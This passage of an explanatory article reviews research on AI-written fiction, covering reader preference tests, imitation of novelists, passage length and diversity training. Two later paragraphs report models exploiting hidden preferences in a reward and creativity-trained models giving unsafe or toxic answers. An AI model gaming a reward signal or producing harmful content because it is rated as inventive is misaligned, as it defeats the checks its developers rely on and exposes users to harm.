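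Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI writing may not be typical readers, but the similar result from a far larger group makes it less likely that the general readers' mild preference was limited to paid participants.

All three chatbots in the study date from 2024, so trained writers might judge current models differently. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in a more recent test, apparently the Villanova experiment, people often rated the AI versions of stories higher until they learned who had written them. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only unlabeled passages and say they don't know whether the preferences would hold if readers knew who wrote each one. For chatbot users,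 a comparison of two AI styles would be more useful than either study.

### Imitation, length and new habits

The study tested imitation of novelists such as Margaret Atwood rather than original work. The instructions specified what happened in each passage, based on a real passage by the author. Writers and models chose the words, but the study didn't test whether a model could think of a story worth telling, and it didn't measure variety. A model trained on one novelist's books might write excellent prose but give every user the same voice, so its default style would still be narrow.

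The passages were also at most about a page and a half long. A novel needs a plot, consistent characters and a reason to keep reading, and a phrase that is pleasant once may become irritating when it keeps recurring. The researchers acknowledge that turning raw output into a publishable book would take a lot of human steering and editing, which the $81 doesn't include.

A different problem with the diversity methods is that a model can satisfy the new measure without becoming more varied in other ways. Training with an even mix of genres might lead a model to write westerns when no one requested them, and those westerns might still all follow the same emotional arc. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found this kind of sameness and tentatively attributes it to hidden preferences in the reward, which training exploits and amplifies. If so, a model trained out of one favoured pattern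 may just adopt another.

Retraining for creativity can also make models less safe. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their creative models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't call for them. Their training data included tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people invent harmful ideas, and an inventive answer can earn a high rating. Raters who judge only creativity can't mark an answer down for being harmful, just as raters who judge one poem at a time can't penalize repetition across poems.
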